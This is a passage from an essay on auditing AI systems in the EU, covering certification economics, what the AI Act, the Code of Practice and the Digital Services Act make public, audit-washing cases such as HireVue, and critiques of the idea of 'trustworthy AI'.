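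Strict auditing also matters to honest companies. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers who cannot recognise trustworthy AI will not pay extra for it, so companies have little reason to make it. To fix this, they propose independent certification of how systems perform in real use. Suppose a sound system is worth €100,000 to a buyer and a faulty one €40,000. In the market of 1,000 systems, a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most €70,000. If a sound system costs €80,000 to make, its maker loses money. The buyer could reasonably pay about €94,000 for a system certified by the strict auditor, which would give the maker a profit, but only about €73,000 for one certified by the lax auditor, which would still be a loss.

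### What the public can see

To judge how strict an audit was, people need to see more than its result. The 2019 guidelines recognised this when they tied the benefit of audits to the availability of reports. EU rules since then vary widely in what they make public:

| | What the public can see | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | For biometric systems outside policing and migration: a database entry with a scan of any certificate, the provider's declaration of conformity and the instructions for use | The notified body's detailed reasons and the technical documentation |
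| Code of Practice | A summary of the company's risk assessment, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full report to the AI Office, and details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets |
| Digital Services Act | The audit report, the risk assessment and the company's response to recommendations | Passages that would reveal confidential information, weaken security or harm users |

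In the AI Act's database, the station software's instructions may be more informative than its certificate. They must state how accurate the software is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A journalist could find the threefold gap in the instructions if the supplier had measured and reported it. The entry for the CV-ranking software would contain only the company's own declaration and instructions, because no outsider has assessed it.

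The public can see much less about the same face recognition system when the police use it. The supplier registers it in a part of the database that only authorities can read, and does not have to include the certificate. This secrecy can be justified, since a suspect who knows the cameras' weaknesses can exploit them, but it also removes public scrutiny from a use in which a false match can lead to an arrest.

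Under the Code, outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office if confidentiality agreements allow it, and the evaluators are meant to keep control over publishing their findings. The company only has to publish a high-level description of the results, and it is exempt from doing so for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Readers may therefore learn that outsiders tested a model without learning how many attempts they made or what they could not test.

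Holznagel could criticise EY's audits of Facebook because the Digital Services Act required the platform to publish them. If a platform removes passages from the published version, it must send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the removals.

A duty to publish does not guarantee that anyone will find the report. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found only 18 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke it. But without a report, job applicants cannot tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the law.

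Companies have serious reasons for wanting confidentiality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who want to sue it, while a rival that says little avoids these risks. Full publication could also help attackers fool the cameras, or spoil a test by revealing its questions. Staff may tell an auditor less if they expect their comments to appear in the press.

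An outside auditor can examine secrets in confidence, but the public has reason to rely on its conclusions only if there is evidence that the auditor is competent and independent. Most of that evidence would not reveal secrets. A notified body could publish the number of people in its tests, the error rates for each group, the version it examined and what it left out, while withholding the source code and any weakness the supplier had not yet fixed.

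Few travellers would read such a report, but their trust could still be justified. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in response to the expert group's 2018 draft, Loi argues that most people's trust is well placed only if a more competent and sceptical minority can check it. That minority needs the skills, motivation and time to do so, as well as the information. Loi also warns against relying on experts alone, since some unfair results become visible only when a system affects real people.

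### Does "trustworthy" just mean "acceptably risky"?

Some critics think the EU's idea of trustworthy AI is confused. Loi asks what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether people are supposed to trust the AI or the people behind it. He also observes that trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the AI HLEG, went further in 2019 and called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

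The final guidelines partly addressed this by extending trustworthiness to everyone involved in a system, as well as the technology. This is sensible, but it means an audit of the software alone covers only part of what has to be trustworthy.

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU equates trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. They call this view of trust simplistic and doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust this way. They also warn that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

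A notified body must decide whether the remaining risk from the station software is acceptable, but its decision doesn't settle whether travellers should trust the organisations involved or accept the cameras. One traveller may accept the risk because there is no other way to get to work, and still distrust the supplier, the railway company and the auditor. Another may trust all three and still object to the cameras.

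Defenders of the Act can reply that product safety law has always worked like this. Inspectors decide that the risk from a lift is acceptable, passengers rely on their judgement, and hardly anyone finds this troubling. The comparison works when people agree on what a product is for and those who bear the risk also get the benefit, as lift passengers mostly do. But the travellers whom the cameras misidentify bear a risk largely for other people's benefit, and may never have agreed to it.

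The AI HLEG's guidelines had also asked for more than acceptable risk, since they required trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's criticism therefore applies less to the assessments than to the claim that an AI system deserves trust because it has passed one. It would be more accurate to describe a certified system as meeting the AI Act's requirements than as trustworthy.

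### Comfort and audit-washing

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of audits through British public life, from company accounts to hospitals and universities. He argued that auditors often checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the quality of its work, and that organisations adapted by producing what auditors could check. Audits could then become a "ritual of verification" that reassured the public but gave it little information.

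*Can AI be Auditable?* quotes an earlier scholar, Brian Pentland, who wrote that audits put management into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". That comfort is harmless if the underlying work is sound, but EY's audit of YouTube shows that an audit can provide comfort without that soundness. EY could confirm that YouTube had documented its recommender, but it disclaimed any assurance about how YouTube's algorithms worked.

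People can also trust qualities that an auditor never checked. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded to websites for their business and security practices, in which shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. In Scharowski and colleagues' 12 interviews, only two people understood "fair user interaction", one of the Swiss label's four categories, as intended. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

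Audit-washing takes advantage of such misunderstandings. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a poor or ill-defined audit can give false assurance that a company complies with the law. Even an accurate audit can give false assurance. In January 2021 HireVue, an American hiring-software company, announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that the auditor had examined one narrow use and left out the facial analysis that critics had attacked.

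EU consumer law bans companies from displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely claiming that someone has approved a product. The law is harder to apply to a company that commissions a real audit of one product and lets customers assume that its other products were audited too. Such a company may also benefit in court, where Brundage and colleagues note that a favourable audit could help to clear it. They present this as an advantage of auditing, and it is one if the auditor examined the fault in dispute, but a judge would need the full report to check that.

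In *Ethics-based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) argue that regular, structured audits can strengthen trust in institutions, but they offer no measurements to show this. They also expect audits to help identify and communicate the values embedded in a system, and to help people find out why it made a decision and how to contest it. They list 16 constraints on auditing, including companies that try to game their audits and auditors who lack access.

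People can benefit from an audit in these ways even if it doesn't reassure them. A traveller who distrusts the cameras, the railway company and the auditor could still use a published error rate to argue that a false match was no surprise and that the guards should have checked it.
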